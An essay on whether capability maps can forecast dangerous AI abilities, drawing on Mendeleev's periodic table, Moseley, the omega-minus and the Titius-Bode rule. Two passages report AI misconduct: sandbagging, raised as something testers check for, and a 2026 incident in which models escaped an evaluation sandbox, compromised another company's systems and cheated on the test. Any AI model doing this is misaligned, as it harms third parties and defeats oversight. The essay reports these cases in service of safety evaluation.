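# Can capability taxonomies predict which dangerous AI abilities arrive next?

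## What a classification can predict and what a forecast of AI danger must say

A classification, or taxonomy, sorts things into groups or places by stated features. Librarians sort books by subject, and biologists sort animals by descent. Most classifications only organize known things, but a few had empty places that scientists later filled with new discoveries. The best-known example is the periodic table, which Dmitri Mendeleev published in 1869 with gaps for elements that no chemist had yet seen. Gap prediction means inferring from an empty place in a classification that something undiscovered fills it, and what that thing is like.

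Researchers now classify what AI systems can do, including dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks. If someone could use the gaps in these classifications as Mendeleev used the gaps in his periodic table, they might be able to predict which dangerous ability will arrive next.

Technology forecasters usually use a simpler method, trend extrapolation, which extends a curve fitted to past measurements. Penn State's *Technological Forecasting*, a course text for project managers, puts it first among the numerical methods. O'Reilly's *Technology Forecasting Methods*, a textbook chapter, describes "direct" methods, which project some measure of a technology's performance without considering the economic, social and structural causes behind it. Trend extrapolation in its simplest form fits that description. It is easy to use because the forecaster needs no theory of why the curve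 rises, but without such a theory nobody can tell when the curve will bend.

### Prediction and accommodation

A scheme can match the facts because its maker already knew them. Fitting a scheme to known facts is called accommodation. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a successful prediction earns a theory more credit than a successful accommodation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by luck. John Stuart Mill thought that such predictions impressed only "the ignorant vulgar".

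The philosopher Patrick Maher gave the case for prediction its clearest form. One person watches 99 flips of a coin, recites the results, and adds that the hundredth flip will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results beforehand, ending in heads, and the first 99 come out as written. The two now hold the same theory on the same evidence, yet nearly everyone would trust the second person more about the last flip. Maher's explanation is that 99 correct calls are evidence of a reliable method. Suppose, as he does to keep things simple, that a method is either perfect or no better than guessing, and let *p* be the chance, before any flips, that this person has a perfect one. After 99 correct calls that chance is

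*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1/2)^99).

Since (1/2)^99 is about 1.6 × 10^−30, an observer who started with a probability of one in a million ends up practically certain. Reciting known results produces no such increase in confidence, because anybody can do it.

Accommodation can still give a hypothesis good support. Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn of black and white tickets. A statistician draws many tickets, works out the share that are black, and proposes that the whole urn has about the same share. The hypothesis comes straight from the data, yet the data support it very well because the statistician already knows how random draws behave. The debate continues, and Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that accommodation has a merit of its own.

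Forecasters don't have to settle the quarrel to use a practical lesson that Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober drew from it. Real data contain noise, and a scheme tailored too closely to past data fits that noise as well, which makes it do worse on new cases. Statisticians call this overfitting. The remedy is to test the scheme on cases that weren't used to make it. This applies to curves as much as to classifications, since a line drawn through five years of scores has been fitted to those scores but not tested on any others.

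### What counts as an AI capability

An AI capability is something a system can do when someone sets it up properly and it tries, whether or not it does so in ordinary use. The idea comes from *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, in which the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose, roughly, that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". They take a language model to be only the mathematical function that scores possible next words or word fragments. They treat the prompt, the rule for picking a word from the scores, the content filters and the tools as background conditions, so the same model may seem able to do a task under one set-up and unable under another. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, according to the second *International AI Safety Report*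 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

The word "tries" matters most for dangerous abilities, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses may still be able to do what was asked. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, therefore lists keeping a version of the model that refuses less often for testing as good practice. It also advises testers to check whether a low score reflects deliberate underperformance.

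To test for a capability, someone has to choose tasks and decide what counts as success. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Testing him only on Yuan vases shows how well he judges Ming ones only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule used to compare AI models, has the same weakness. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar items, rather than as a benchmark's name or the result of a single item. This definition is useful to engineers deciding where to add training data, but it would wrongly count a model that could write a working computer virus and consistently declines to as lacking that capability. The "if it tried" definition therefore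 suits dangerous capabilities better.

A dangerous capability is one that could cause or enable severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer by Carter Musheno for the Washington think tank CSIS, limits the term to skills that materially weaken some constraint on a credible path to harm, which excludes many impressive skills. Musheno describes the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor as a gate. The actor's existing expertise, money, materials and access form a ladder, and AI can add rungs to it.

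In one study that Musheno cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage laboratory work. Both studies measured uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources alone. Uplift depends on the person as well as the model. The same skill may be what a novice lacks but unnecessary for a state laboratory, and nobody can determine that difference from a description of the model alone.

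A capability map is any structured scheme of AI capabilities, such as a list, a set of scales, a hierarchy or a chain of prerequisites. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) maps prerequisites for models that handle images as well as text, using a graph with arrows to each task from the tasks it depends on. Testers measure a model's success rate on a task in three conditions: unaided, with correct answers to the prerequisite tasks, and with false ones. A model that fails unaided but succeeds with the correct answers has the final skill but lacks a prerequisite. We would expect it to manage the whole task soon after it masters the earlier step, which is already a small forecast. No capability map of any kind has become standard; Bengio and colleagues find "no widely accepted taxonomy for capabilities".

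### Four things a forecast may state

Penn State's course text defines technological forecasting as predicting a technology's characteristics and timing. That definition is too coarse for AI danger. A forecast may state that an ability will exist, what it will be like, which abilities it will come before or after, and when it will arrive. Getting one of these right can leave the others unsettled.

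A gap in a classification can show that something is missing, and sometimes what it will be like, without showing when it will turn up. Mendeleev predicted that one of the elements missing from his periodic table would have an atomic mass of 72, and germanium, which Clemens Winkler discovered in 1886, has a mass of 72.6. But because the table ordered elements by weight, Mendeleev could not use it to predict the year of the discovery or which missing element chemists would find first.

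A prediction can also give the order of events without giving their dates or whether they will happen at all. If a university requires calculus before differential equations, a student who passes both will pass calculus first, but she may never take either. Musheno's ladder can be used in this way, because it shows which rungs an actor still lacks but not when the actor will reach them.

The time horizon is the standard example of a measure that can be used to forecast when abilities will arrive but not what they will be. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human needs. Bengio and colleagues report that for software tasks, at 80% success, this length had been doubling about every seven months. Extending the curve gives a year for tasks of any chosen length, but it doesn't show whether a task of that length is repairing a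 payroll program or breaking into a hospital's computer systems.

The question of which dangerous capability comes next is about order, but an answer is useful only if it also describes the capability in enough detail for someone to build a test for it.

### Why the choice of tests comes before the model

Developers have to name dangers in advance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks that specify capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without adequate safeguards. A typical entry is the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making and using a biological weapon. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers identify these capabilities through threat modelling, in which they choose broad areas of risk, work out with specialists how a disaster in each might unfold, and design tests from those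 scenarios.

Testing for every possible danger would take too much time and money. Comparing a new model with an older one on benchmarks takes days. Testing whether it removes a specific bottleneck, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill, can take a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold of concern. Simulating a large part of an attack, with some participants using the model and others working without it, costs so much that the Forum doubts it is feasible for every model. General benchmarks may still catch an unexpected jump, and specialists can investigate a novel ability when one appears, but a danger left off the list gets much less scrutiny than those on it.

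Waiting for the finished model is not safe either. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, partly to get information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. OpenAI was testing the models for cyberattack abilities, so it had the right kind of danger in mind, but it seems to have misjudged how advanced the models were and how much containment they needed.

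Governments face the same problem at a slower pace. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma" because rules made early may be useless or harmful, while rules that wait for conclusive evidence may come after the damage. They also say that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge, and that experts disagree about how unpredictable sudden jumps in capability are. The Frontier Model Forum calls the science of capability prediction "nascent". Even a forecast without dates would be useful if it put the dangers in the right order, because a developer with money for only two large studies could use that order to choose them.

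### The argument for capability maps

The hope that classification could supply such an order rests on an argument with four premises.

1. Some classifications have predicted members that nobody had yet found.
2. They did so because of properties that we can identify.
3. Capability maps have those properties, or could have them.
4. What such maps predict includes which dangerous capability comes next.

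Conclusion: capability maps can forecast dangerous capabilities better than trend extrapolation can.

Premise 1 is a historical claim, and one good case would establish it. Premise 2 needs more than a list of successes, because a property shared by every successful scheme doesn't explain their success if the failed schemes had it too. The words "or could have them" make premise 3 easier to defend but less useful, since a map that might be improved someday gives no warning now. Premise 4 requires predicting the order in which abilities will arrive, and the gaps in Mendeleev's table didn't show the order in which the missing elements would be discovered.

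The conclusion does not yet follow, even if all four premises are granted, because it contains the word "better" and the premises include no comparison. Accuracy alone cannot serve as the standard because, as the US National Academies noted in a 2010 report on technology forecasting, nobody can know beforehand which forecasts are accurate. But people can examine past forecasts whose outcomes are now known. A method therefore counts as better only if it beats the simple alternative on cases that its makers did not fit it to.

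A forecaster can fit a separate curve to each of several benchmarks, such as one for hacking and one for laboratory troubleshooting, and see which curve reaches a worrying level first. This simple method is stronger than it looks. It predicts an order without any taxonomy beyond the choice of benchmarks, and a capability taxonomy has to improve on that prediction.

The scoring should also count false alarms. A list of every imaginable danger would include the next one, but it wouldn't help a developer decide what to test. For claims about existence, the score should therefore compare the capabilities that arrived with those that were predicted but never did. For claims about order, it can measure how often the forecast put the right capability first in each pair, given that random guessing would be right half the time. For dates, it can measure the error in months. Claims about character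 are the hardest to score fairly because a vague description fits almost anything, and the only real protection is for the forecaster to write down beforehand what would count as a miss.

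## Gaps that were filled: chemical elements and subatomic particles

Chemistry and particle physics each provide a good case for the first premise. In both, scientists predicted measurable properties before the discovery, so vague descriptions can't explain the match. How they derived those numbers matters here as much as their success, because anyone hoping to predict a missing ability from a capability map would need an equivalent method.

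### How Mendeleev described an element he had never seen

In 1869 chemists knew just over sixty elements and had estimated their atomic weights, which compare the mass of each element's atoms with that of hydrogen atoms. Mendeleev listed the elements by weight and broke the list into rows so that chemically similar elements stood in the same column, or group. His first paper on the subject already had question marks beside the weights 45, 68 and 70, where he expected unknown elements (Scerri and Worrall, 2001, *Prediction and the Periodic Table*).

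Mendeleev then gave the groups a chemical definition. By November 1870, he had linked them to their members' highest oxidation states, roughly the most oxygen that each atom can hold (Stewart, 2019, *The limits of Mendeleev's insight*). If R stands for any element, the typical oxides from group I to group VIII are R₂O, RO, R₂O₃, RO₂, R₂O₅, RO₃, R₂O₇ and RO₄, so each step adds half an oxygen atom per atom of R. The oxides also become less basic and more acidic from left to right along a row. Pulkkinen, in *The Value of Completeness*, argues that this series of formulas guided Mendeleev's predictions, and that he could predict only because he had first fitted the known elements into his system.

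Mendeleev found the gaps by using atomic weights and oxide formulas together. Calcium has an atomic weight of 40, and the next heavier element in his table, titanium, has a weight of 48. He put titanium in group IV because its highest oxide, TiO₂, has that group's formula. This left a blank after calcium in group III, where titanium would have gone by weight alone.

Mendeleev worked out the properties of a missing element from its neighbours in the row and column of his table. Selenium, which chemists already knew, shows how well this could work. Its neighbours are sulphur (atomic weight 32), tellurium (125), arsenic (75) and bromine (80). Their weights average 78, the weight he listed for selenium.

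His best-known prediction was "eka-silicon", the next member of silicon's group. (*Eka* is Sanskrit for "one", and he used *dvi* and *tri*, "two" and "three", for places further down.) Its neighbours were silicon (28), tin (118), arsenic (75) and another blank, eka-aluminium. He put eka-aluminium at about 68, close to the average for aluminium, zinc and indium, which is (27.3 + 65 + 113) / 3 = 68.4. He didn't show his working for eka-silicon, but the same averaging gives

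(28 + 118 + 75 + 68) / 4 = 72.25,

and he published 72. He treated atomic volume, which is atomic weight divided by density, in the same way. The table compares the results with germanium.

| Property | Known relatives | Eka-silicon, predicted | Germanium, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | silicon 28, tin 118 | 72 | 72.6 |
| Atomic volume (cm³) | silicon 11, tin 16 | 13 | 13.6 |
| Density (g/cm³), from the two rows above | | 5.5 | 5.3 |
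| Highest oxide | SiO₂, SnO₂ | EsO₂ | GeO₂ |

The method left some room for judgement. The midpoint of 11 and 16 is 13.5, and Mendeleev never explained why he preferred 13. He also chose which neighbouring elements to trust. *Mendeleev's predictions* (Stewart, 2018) explains that for eka-boron, the blank after calcium, Mendeleev thought boron an unreliable guide and knew too little about the heavier members of the group, so he relied mainly on calcium and titanium, whose atomic weights average 44. Scandium, which filled the blank in 1879, has an atomic weight of 44.96.

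Mendeleev described eka-silicon precisely enough for other chemists to recognize it when he did not. After germanium was discovered, some chemists thought it was a missing element related to antimony, and Mendeleev suggested it was one related to cadmium. As Stewart recounts, Viktor von Richter and Lothar Meyer matched it to eka-silicon.

Mendeleev also used the table to correct errors about known elements. Chemists had given uranium an atomic weight of 120, which would have put it between tin and antimony, where the table had no free column. He doubled the figure to 240, which placed uranium below tungsten, and the modern value is 238.

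### Fifteen predictions and a missing group

Mendeleev predicted at least a dozen other elements, most of them in passing and without giving reasons. The list below gives the fifteen predictions Stewart discusses. Its last column shows whether each element's blank lay between known elements in its row of the periodic table, ignoring any blank next to it.

| Mendeleev's name | Predicted weight | What chemists found | Between known elements? |
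|---|---|---|---|
| Eka-aluminium | 68 | gallium, 69.7 (1875) | yes |
| Eka-boron | 44 | scandium, 45.0 (1879) | yes |
| Eka-silicon | 72 | germanium, 72.6 (1886) | yes |
| Dvi-tellurium | 212 | polonium, 209 (1898) | no |
| Eka-tantalum | 235 | protactinium, 231 (1917) | yes |
| Tri-manganese | 190 | rhenium, 186.2 (1925) | yes |
| Eka-manganese | 100 | technetium, 98 (1937) | yes |
| Dvi-caesium | 220 | francium, 223 (1939) | no |
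| Eka-molybdenum | 140 | nothing | no |
| Eka-niobium | 146 | nothing | no |
| Eka-cadmium | 155 | nothing | no |
| Eka-iodine | 170 | nothing | no |
| Eka-caesium | 175 | nothing | no |
| Coronium | 0.4 | nothing | no |
| Aether | 0.17 | nothing | no |

Eight of the fifteen predictions came true. Eric Scerri, who co-wrote the 2001 paper, calls a success rate of half "clearly not outstanding" in a passage that Stewart quotes. He concludes that the predictions can't have been what mattered most in persuading chemists to accept the table. *Where Mendeleev was wrong* (Lente, 2019) gives a lower success rate, listing 24 predicted elements, including unnamed ones, of which chemists eventually found ten.

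Stewart objects to counting all the misses equally. Five of them, from eka-molybdenum to eka-caesium, fall where the lanthanides belong. The lanthanides are a run of metals, starting with lanthanum, that are too alike to spread out across the groups as other elements do. Mendeleev's table alternated rows of seven and eleven elements, which together make eighteen. That is the right interval between related elements until just after barium, where the lanthanides interrupt it. He kept to the alternation and so created a block of empty places that Stewart calls a "dead zone". The heavier relatives of molybdenum, niobium and cadmium are tungsten, tantalum and mercury, which chemists already knew and which stood beyond the block. Mendeleev had in effect predicted an extra element between each pair of known relatives.

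On this reading, the five failures are one mistake repeated five times. That explanation seems right, but it is harder to justify counting them as a single failure. The successes weren't independent either, since most of them came from the same eighteen-element interval, and merging the failures while counting each success separately makes the table look more accurate than it was. A chemist in 1871 who looked for all five elements would also have wasted five searches, however many errors lay behind the predictions.

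The last column of the table is more useful than either total. All six predictions for blanks between known elements in their row came true, but only two of the other nine did. For three of the six, averaging the neighbours' atomic weights gives almost the same figure as Mendeleev's. Molybdenum and ruthenium, at 96 and 104, give 100 for eka-manganese, tungsten and osmium give 189.5 for tri-manganese, and thorium and uranium give 235.5 for eka-tantalum. This division is itself an accommodation, because it was made after the results were known, and it rests on only fifteen cases. But there is good reason to expect it, because chemists could interpolate when a blank had known elements on both sides, while the other blanks required some extrapolation.

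The two lightest elements on the list show how badly extrapolation could go. In 1904 Mendeleev proposed that the aether, the medium that many physicists still thought carried light, was a chemical element lighter than hydrogen. He also added coronium, which astronomers had invented to explain a green line in the spectrum of the Sun's outer atmosphere. The line actually comes from highly ionised iron. To estimate the aether's weight, Mendeleev took the ratios between successive noble gases. Xenon weighs 1.56 times as much as krypton, krypton 2.15 times as much as argon, and argon 9.5 times as much as helium. Lente reconstructs the next step as fitting a parabola to these ratios, which gives 23.6 for the ratio of helium to aether and so an aether weight of 4 / 23.6 = 0.17. A parabola can pass exactly through any three points with different horizontal positions, so the perfect fit was no evidence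 for the estimate.

A list of Mendeleev's predictions doesn't show the elements he failed to predict. His 1871 table had no column for the noble gases, a group that includes helium, neon and argon, and nothing in the data suggested one. Large jumps in atomic weight had revealed the other gaps, such as 8 units from calcium to titanium and 10 from zinc to arsenic. From chlorine to potassium, where argon belongs, the jump was only 3.5. The noble gases also formed no known oxides, so their absence left no gap in the sequence of oxide formulas. When William Ramsay's laboratory identified argon in the 1890s, Mendeleev at first argued that it was a form of nitrogen with three atoms per molecule.

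Ramsay soon found more gases of the same kind, and they fitted into a new column between the halogens (fluorine's group) and the alkali metals (sodium's group). Scerri and Worrall argue that accommodating argon did as much for the table's standing as Mendeleev's famous predictions. But nobody could have used Mendeleev's method to predict the new column, because the method worked on single gaps in columns whose other members were known, and no member of this column was known.

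### How Moseley turned the blanks into a count

Another weakness of atomic weight as a guide to gaps was that it rises unevenly. Chemists could not tell from the weights of hydrogen (1) and helium (4) whether another element lay between them. Atomic weight also puts a few elements in the wrong order. Tellurium weighs more than iodine, although its chemistry places it before iodine, and Mendeleev assumed that its measured weight was wrong.

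In 1913 the English physicist Henry Moseley tested a different way of ordering the elements. Anton van den Broek, a Dutch economist and amateur scientist, had suggested that an element's position in the list equals the electric charge of its atomic nucleus. Moseley (1913) put samples on a small truck inside an evacuated tube and drew them one by one into a beam of electrons, which made each element give off X-rays at frequencies of its own. The rays struck a crystal, which reflected each wavelength only at certain angles, and a photographic plate recorded the angle. He found that for the strongest line

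√frequency ∝ *Z* − 1,

where *Z* is a whole number that goes up by one from each element to the next. It became known as the atomic number.

Moseley scaled the square roots so that each should equal *Z* − 1. He got 19.00 for calcium, 20.99 for titanium and 21.96 for vanadium. He had not measured scandium, but even somebody who had never heard of it could tell from the jump of two after calcium that one element was missing. There was a similar jump between molybdenum (41.2) and ruthenium (43.6), but no known element belonged between them. The method also settled disputes about order. It placed cobalt (26.00) before nickel (27.04), although cobalt is slightly heavier.

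Atomic number is an ordering variable, a measurable quantity that fixes each thing's place in a classification. Because it takes only whole values, it also provides a completeness rule, a way to determine which places exist and how many members are missing. Moseley concluded that "three, and only three" more elements, numbers 43, 61 and 75, were likely between aluminium and gold. Leaving too many or too few places would have broken the regular pattern in the elements' X-ray frequencies.

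Moseley's count of gaps was one too low because he gave thulium two places, following a chemist's report that it was two elements. This moved the elements after it up by one and hid the gap at 72. He noticed the error soon after publishing. A completeness rule can therefore give a wrong total if people have misidentified some known members, although in this case the same X-ray method could correct the mistake.

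The rule also excluded proposed elements more cleanly than atomic weights could have. American Scientist's *Master of Missing Elements* (2014) describes how Moseley ruled out any element between hydrogen and helium, where Mendeleev and several others had predicted one or more. In 1914 the French chemist Georges Urbain brought him a sample of "celtium", a supposed new element that already appeared in some published tables. Within hours Moseley found that it was a mixture of known rare earths.

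Once other scientists had extended the count to uranium, number 92, they knew that exactly seven elements were missing. American Scientist lists the dates when researchers found them.

| Atomic number | Element | Year found | Place in order of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | technetium | 1937 | 4th |
| 61 | promethium | 1945 | 7th |
| 72 | hafnium | 1923 | 2nd |
| 75 | rhenium | 1925 | 3rd |
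| 85 | astatine | 1940 | 6th |
| 87 | francium | 1939 | 5th |
| 91 | protactinium | 1917 | 1st |

This is close to the best case for gap prediction. Chemists knew how many elements remained, where each belonged and which X-ray lines would identify it, but the last of the seven still took until 1945. Atomic number did not predict the order of discovery. Of the 21 possible pairs among the seven elements, the element with the lower number was found first in 8 and the one with the higher number in 13, which is not far from the even split expected by chance.

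The order of discovery depended mostly on how hard each element was to obtain. Science News' *A Tale of Seven Elements* explains that five of the seven were missing largely because they are highly radioactive and decay away. The other two, hafnium and rhenium, were among the first three to be found. Francium's longest-lived form has a half-life of about 21 minutes, and the Earth's crust contains perhaps 30 grams of the element. Emilio Segrè and Carlo Perrier identified technetium in a molybdenum plate that had been irradiated in California. A chemist forecasting the order in 1914 would have needed information about nuclear stability and future particle accelerators that the periodic table didn't contain.

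So even an exact ordering variable and a complete list of gaps did not supply the order that the fourth premise needs.

### The tenth particle

In the second case, physicists in the 1950s were finding new subatomic particles in cosmic rays and collision experiments faster than they could explain them. They sorted the particles by properties such as electric charge and "strangeness", a whole-number label introduced to explain why some of them lived longer than expected. In 1961 Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman independently proposed the Eightfold Way, a scheme that groups particles affected by the strong nuclear force into families.

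The families come from a symmetry called SU(3). If a figure looks the same after every quarter turn, as a square does, and has one corner away from its centre, it must have three more, because each turn carries the corner to a new position. The operations of SU(3) similarly carry one particle into another, so if the symmetry holds, a family must be complete. SU(3) allows only certain family sizes, including 1, 8, 10 and 27. The symmetry is only approximate, since the particles in a family differ in mass.

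Cheng's *On the prediction of the Omega minus baryon* traces the evidence up to a 1962 conference in Geneva. It concerns baryons, the class of particles that includes protons and neutrons, with a spin of 3/2. Physicists had known four of them, the deltas, with strangeness 0, since 1952. They found three with strangeness −1 in 1961, and researchers at the conference reported two more with strangeness −2. These nine could belong to a family of 10 or 27. The larger family would have included a particle with strangeness +1, which should have appeared in collisions between kaons and protons or neutrons, but experiments had found no sign of it. That left the family of 10, which has rows of four, three, two and one. The nine known particles filled the first three rows. The missing particle had to have strangeness −3 and a negative charge, and Gell-Mann named it the omega-minus.

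He could also say how heavy it would be. In a ten-member family, the formula that he and Susumu Okubo had developed for masses comes down to equal steps from each row to the next. With present-day values, the average masses of the three known rows are about 1,232, 1,385 and 1,533 MeV (the unit of energy in which physicists state particle masses; a proton is about 938). The steps are 153 and 148, with an average of 150.5, so the fourth row should lie at about

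1,533 + 150.5 ≈ 1,684 MeV.

Using the figures available in 1962, Gell-Mann predicted that the omega-minus particle would have a mass of 1,685 MeV. He also named a collision likely to produce it and three ways it might decay. In 1964 a team fired kaons into a chamber of liquid hydrogen, as he had suggested, and found a particle of 1,686 ± 12 MeV that decayed in one of those three ways. Later measurements put the mass at about 1,672 MeV, so his prediction was less than 1% too high.

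The omega-minus was the scheme's second success of this kind. The first, Cheng notes, was the eta meson, which physicists tend to forget. Only seven particles of its type were known when Gell-Mann assigned them to a family of eight in 1961, and experimenters found the eighth that same year. The eta attracted much less attention than the omega-minus, partly because it decayed differently from what Gell-Mann had expected and theorists had to do more work to identify it. The omega-minus was also a sharper test, because a rival scheme by Shoichi Sakata used the same symmetry but had no ten-member family.

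In 1964 Gell-Mann and George Zweig each explained the pattern by proposing that baryons consist of three smaller particles, which Gell-Mann called quarks, and that quarks come in three kinds: up, down and strange. There are ten ways to combine three quarks from these three kinds if repeats are allowed. Four of these combinations contain no strange quark, three contain one, two contain two, and one contains three, which matches the rows of the family. Each row down replaces one lighter quark with a heavier strange quark, which is roughly why the masses rise evenly. The omega-minus is the combination with three strange quarks. Gell-Mann had found the right gap before anyone had confirmed what the particles were made of, as Mendeleev had without knowing about atomic nuclei.

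### Whether an empty place is evidence

Some philosophers find this kind of success puzzling, because a place in a mathematical pattern is only a feature of the mathematics, and it is not obvious why it should show what exists. *Avoiding reification* (Ginammi, 2016) summarises Mark Steiner's 1998 argument that modern physicists often make discoveries through purely formal reasoning of this sort, and that the usual standards of scientific method apparently cannot account for it.

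Sorin Bangu sharpened the objection in 2008. He reconstructed the omega-minus prediction as an argument that depends on what he called the reification principle. Under this principle, if one element of a mathematical description stands for something physical, a physicist may conclude that any formally similar element does too. Nine places in the pattern stood for particles and the tenth was like the others, so there had to be a tenth particle. Bangu held that the prediction is not logically sound without this principle and that nobody can justify the principle. He compared the idea behind it to numerology and astrology.

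The principle that every gap in a classification corresponds to something real is false as a general rule. The places for eka-niobium and eka-iodine looked like any other blanks in Mendeleev's table, but no such elements exist. The dispute is about whether Gell-Mann needed the principle for his prediction.

Ginammi argues that he didn't. The mathematics represents the known particles well, so it is a good source of hypotheses about others, which experiments then test. On this view, if there had been no tenth particle, the pattern would have had a spare place with no physical meaning. Only a particle with the wrong properties would have contradicted the scheme. Otávio Bueno and Steven French reached a similar conclusion in 2018, adding that the success of physicists' wider programme had given them indirect evidence for the tenth particle.

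In 2023 Tricard found a weak point in both replies. If unfilled places do not count against a family, physicists had no reason to reject the family of 27 when its particle with strangeness +1 failed to appear. They did reject it, so they must have assumed that a family with a missing member is wrong. Tricard thinks the symmetry justifies this assumption, because it makes all the members instances of a single law, and generalising from known instances of a law to unknown ones is ordinary induction. He also says the prediction was about what is possible, namely that particles of this kind would appear if somebody produced the right collisions.

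Cheng accepts much of this and adds a reason to expect possible particles to turn up. In quantum mechanics, any process that no law forbids has some chance of happening, so with enough collisions it eventually will. Gell-Mann was more cautious than the all-or-nothing rule suggests, and wrote in 1962 that missing members wouldn't necessarily prove the symmetry wrong, since it might just be badly violated. He and Ne'eman treated the scheme as provisional, and Cheng thinks they made the prediction largely to test it against rivals such as Sakata's.

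This seems the best answer to Bangu. Gell-Mann had a specific rule, evidence that it had already worked for other families, and an experiment that could show it to be wrong, so he did not have to believe that every place in a pattern is occupied. The tenth place counted as evidence only because the rule itself had support. Cheng similarly argues that such reasoning is fully justified only when data require the mathematical structure. Physicists who extended this reasoning to supersymmetry, which assigns every known particle an undiscovered partner, had no such data, and experiments have not found any of the partners.

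## Classifications that predicted wrongly or not at all

The second premise has to be tested against failures as well as successes, because studying only the periodic table and the omega-minus could make a gap in a regular pattern seem a good guide to what is missing. Many gaps in other patterns were never filled. Some popular classifications gave nobody a reason to look for anything new, and one led crystallographers to think a real kind of solid was impossible.

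### A rule that worked twice

In 1766 the German astronomer Johann Daniel Titius added a rule for the planets' distances from the Sun to a book he was translating. Johann Elert Bode popularised it a few years later. Krajnović (2016), in *The contrivance of Neptune*, gives the formula as

*a* = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^*n*,

where *a* is the distance in astronomical units (AU), and one unit is the Earth's distance from the Sun. Venus has *n* = 0, Earth has *n* = 1, and each place further out adds one. Mercury has *n* = −∞, which makes the second term zero. The place *n* = 3, between Mars and Jupiter, was empty. The rule gives 0.4 + 0.3 × 8 = 2.8 AU for that place, 0.4 + 0.3 × 64 = 19.6 AU for the first planet beyond Saturn, and 0.4 + 0.3 × 128 = 38.8 AU for the one after that.

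| Body | *n* | Rule (AU) | True distance (AU) | Error | Known in 1766? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | −∞ | 0.4 | 0.39 | 3% | yes |
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 | 3% | yes |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% | yes |
| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 | 5% | yes |
| Ceres | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 | 1% | no (1801) |
| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0% | yes |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 4% | yes |
| Uranus | 6 | 19.6 | 19.2 | 2% | no (1781) |
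| Neptune | 7 | 38.8 | 30.1 | 29% | no (1846) |

The rule had been made to fit the six known planets, so its match with them was not a test. Uranus was a fair test, because William Herschel found it in 1781 without using the rule. Its distance fitted the rule, which encouraged astronomers to look for the planet missing between Mars and Jupiter, and Franz Xaver von Zach began assembling a network of observers. According to *That Star Is Not on the Map* (2021), they were still getting organised when Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres. Ceres was very small for a planet (the whole asteroid belt, including Ceres, has about 3% of the Moon's mass), but astronomers counted the prediction as a success.

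An astronomer in 1801 therefore had two predictions accurate to about 2% as evidence for the rule. Maher's argument about the coin flips would have supported trusting it. But that argument allowed only for perfect methods and guesswork, and this rule was neither, because it worked as far out as Uranus and failed beyond it.

The rule failed for Neptune, although it had played a part in the planet's discovery. In the 1840s Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each tried to locate an unseen planet from irregularities in the motion of Uranus. A light planet nearby can pull on Uranus about as strongly as a heavy one further away, so both started by assuming the distance that the rule gave. Le Verrier's final orbit had an average distance of 36.15 AU, and Adams's 37.25 AU. Observers in Berlin still found Neptune about one degree from where Le Verrier had told them to look, because his orbit was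 elongated and came in to about 33 AU at that date. He had calculated the direction using Newton's theory of gravity. Less than a month later, Krajnović recounts, Adams and James Challis used new observations to calculate the planet's distance, which was much too small for the rule.

Mercury had already given reason to doubt the formula. The next place inward from Venus should be *n* = −1, which gives 0.55 AU, but Mercury is at 0.39 AU. Hayes and Tremaine (1997), in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*, point out that the only reason to assign Mercury *n* = −∞ instead is that it fits better. Doing so also leaves infinitely many empty places between Mercury and Venus, at 0.55, 0.475, 0.4375 AU and so on. Bode's readers could have calculated this, and they could also have asked why the distances should follow the formula at all, which nobody could explain.

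Hayes and Tremaine tested how remarkable the fit was. They randomly generated thousands of imaginary nine-planet systems, rejecting any in which neighbouring planets were too close, and fitted each with a formula of the same type. With strict spacing requirements, the imaginary systems fitted about as well as the real one. The Solar System fitted clearly better only when they allowed each fit to include one extra gap and omit up to three planets. Astronomers had devised those exceptions to suit the Solar System.

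Planets tend to have roughly regular spacing because each keeps others out of a zone that widens with its distance from the Sun. Suppose the zone extends a quarter of that distance in each direction. If the planets are packed so tightly that neighboring zones touch, each is 1.25 / 0.75 = 1.67 times as far out as the last. Looser packing makes the ratio vary. This mechanism does not fix exact distances or guarantee a planet in every expected position.

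### Predicted planets around other stars

Astronomers could test the idea on a larger scale once NASA's Kepler space telescope had found many stars with several planets. Kepler detected planets by the slight dimming of a star when a planet passed in front of it. Bovaird and Lineweaver (2013), in *Exoplanet Predictions Based on the Generalised Titius-Bode Relation*, took 68 systems with at least four known planets, most of them from Kepler, and fitted each with

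*P*ₙ = *P*₀ × α^*n*,

where *P*ₙ is the time that planet *n* takes to go round its star, and *P*₀ and α are constants chosen separately for each system. They inserted extra planets where this improved the fit enough, and usually added one beyond the outermost known planet. This gave 141 predictions.

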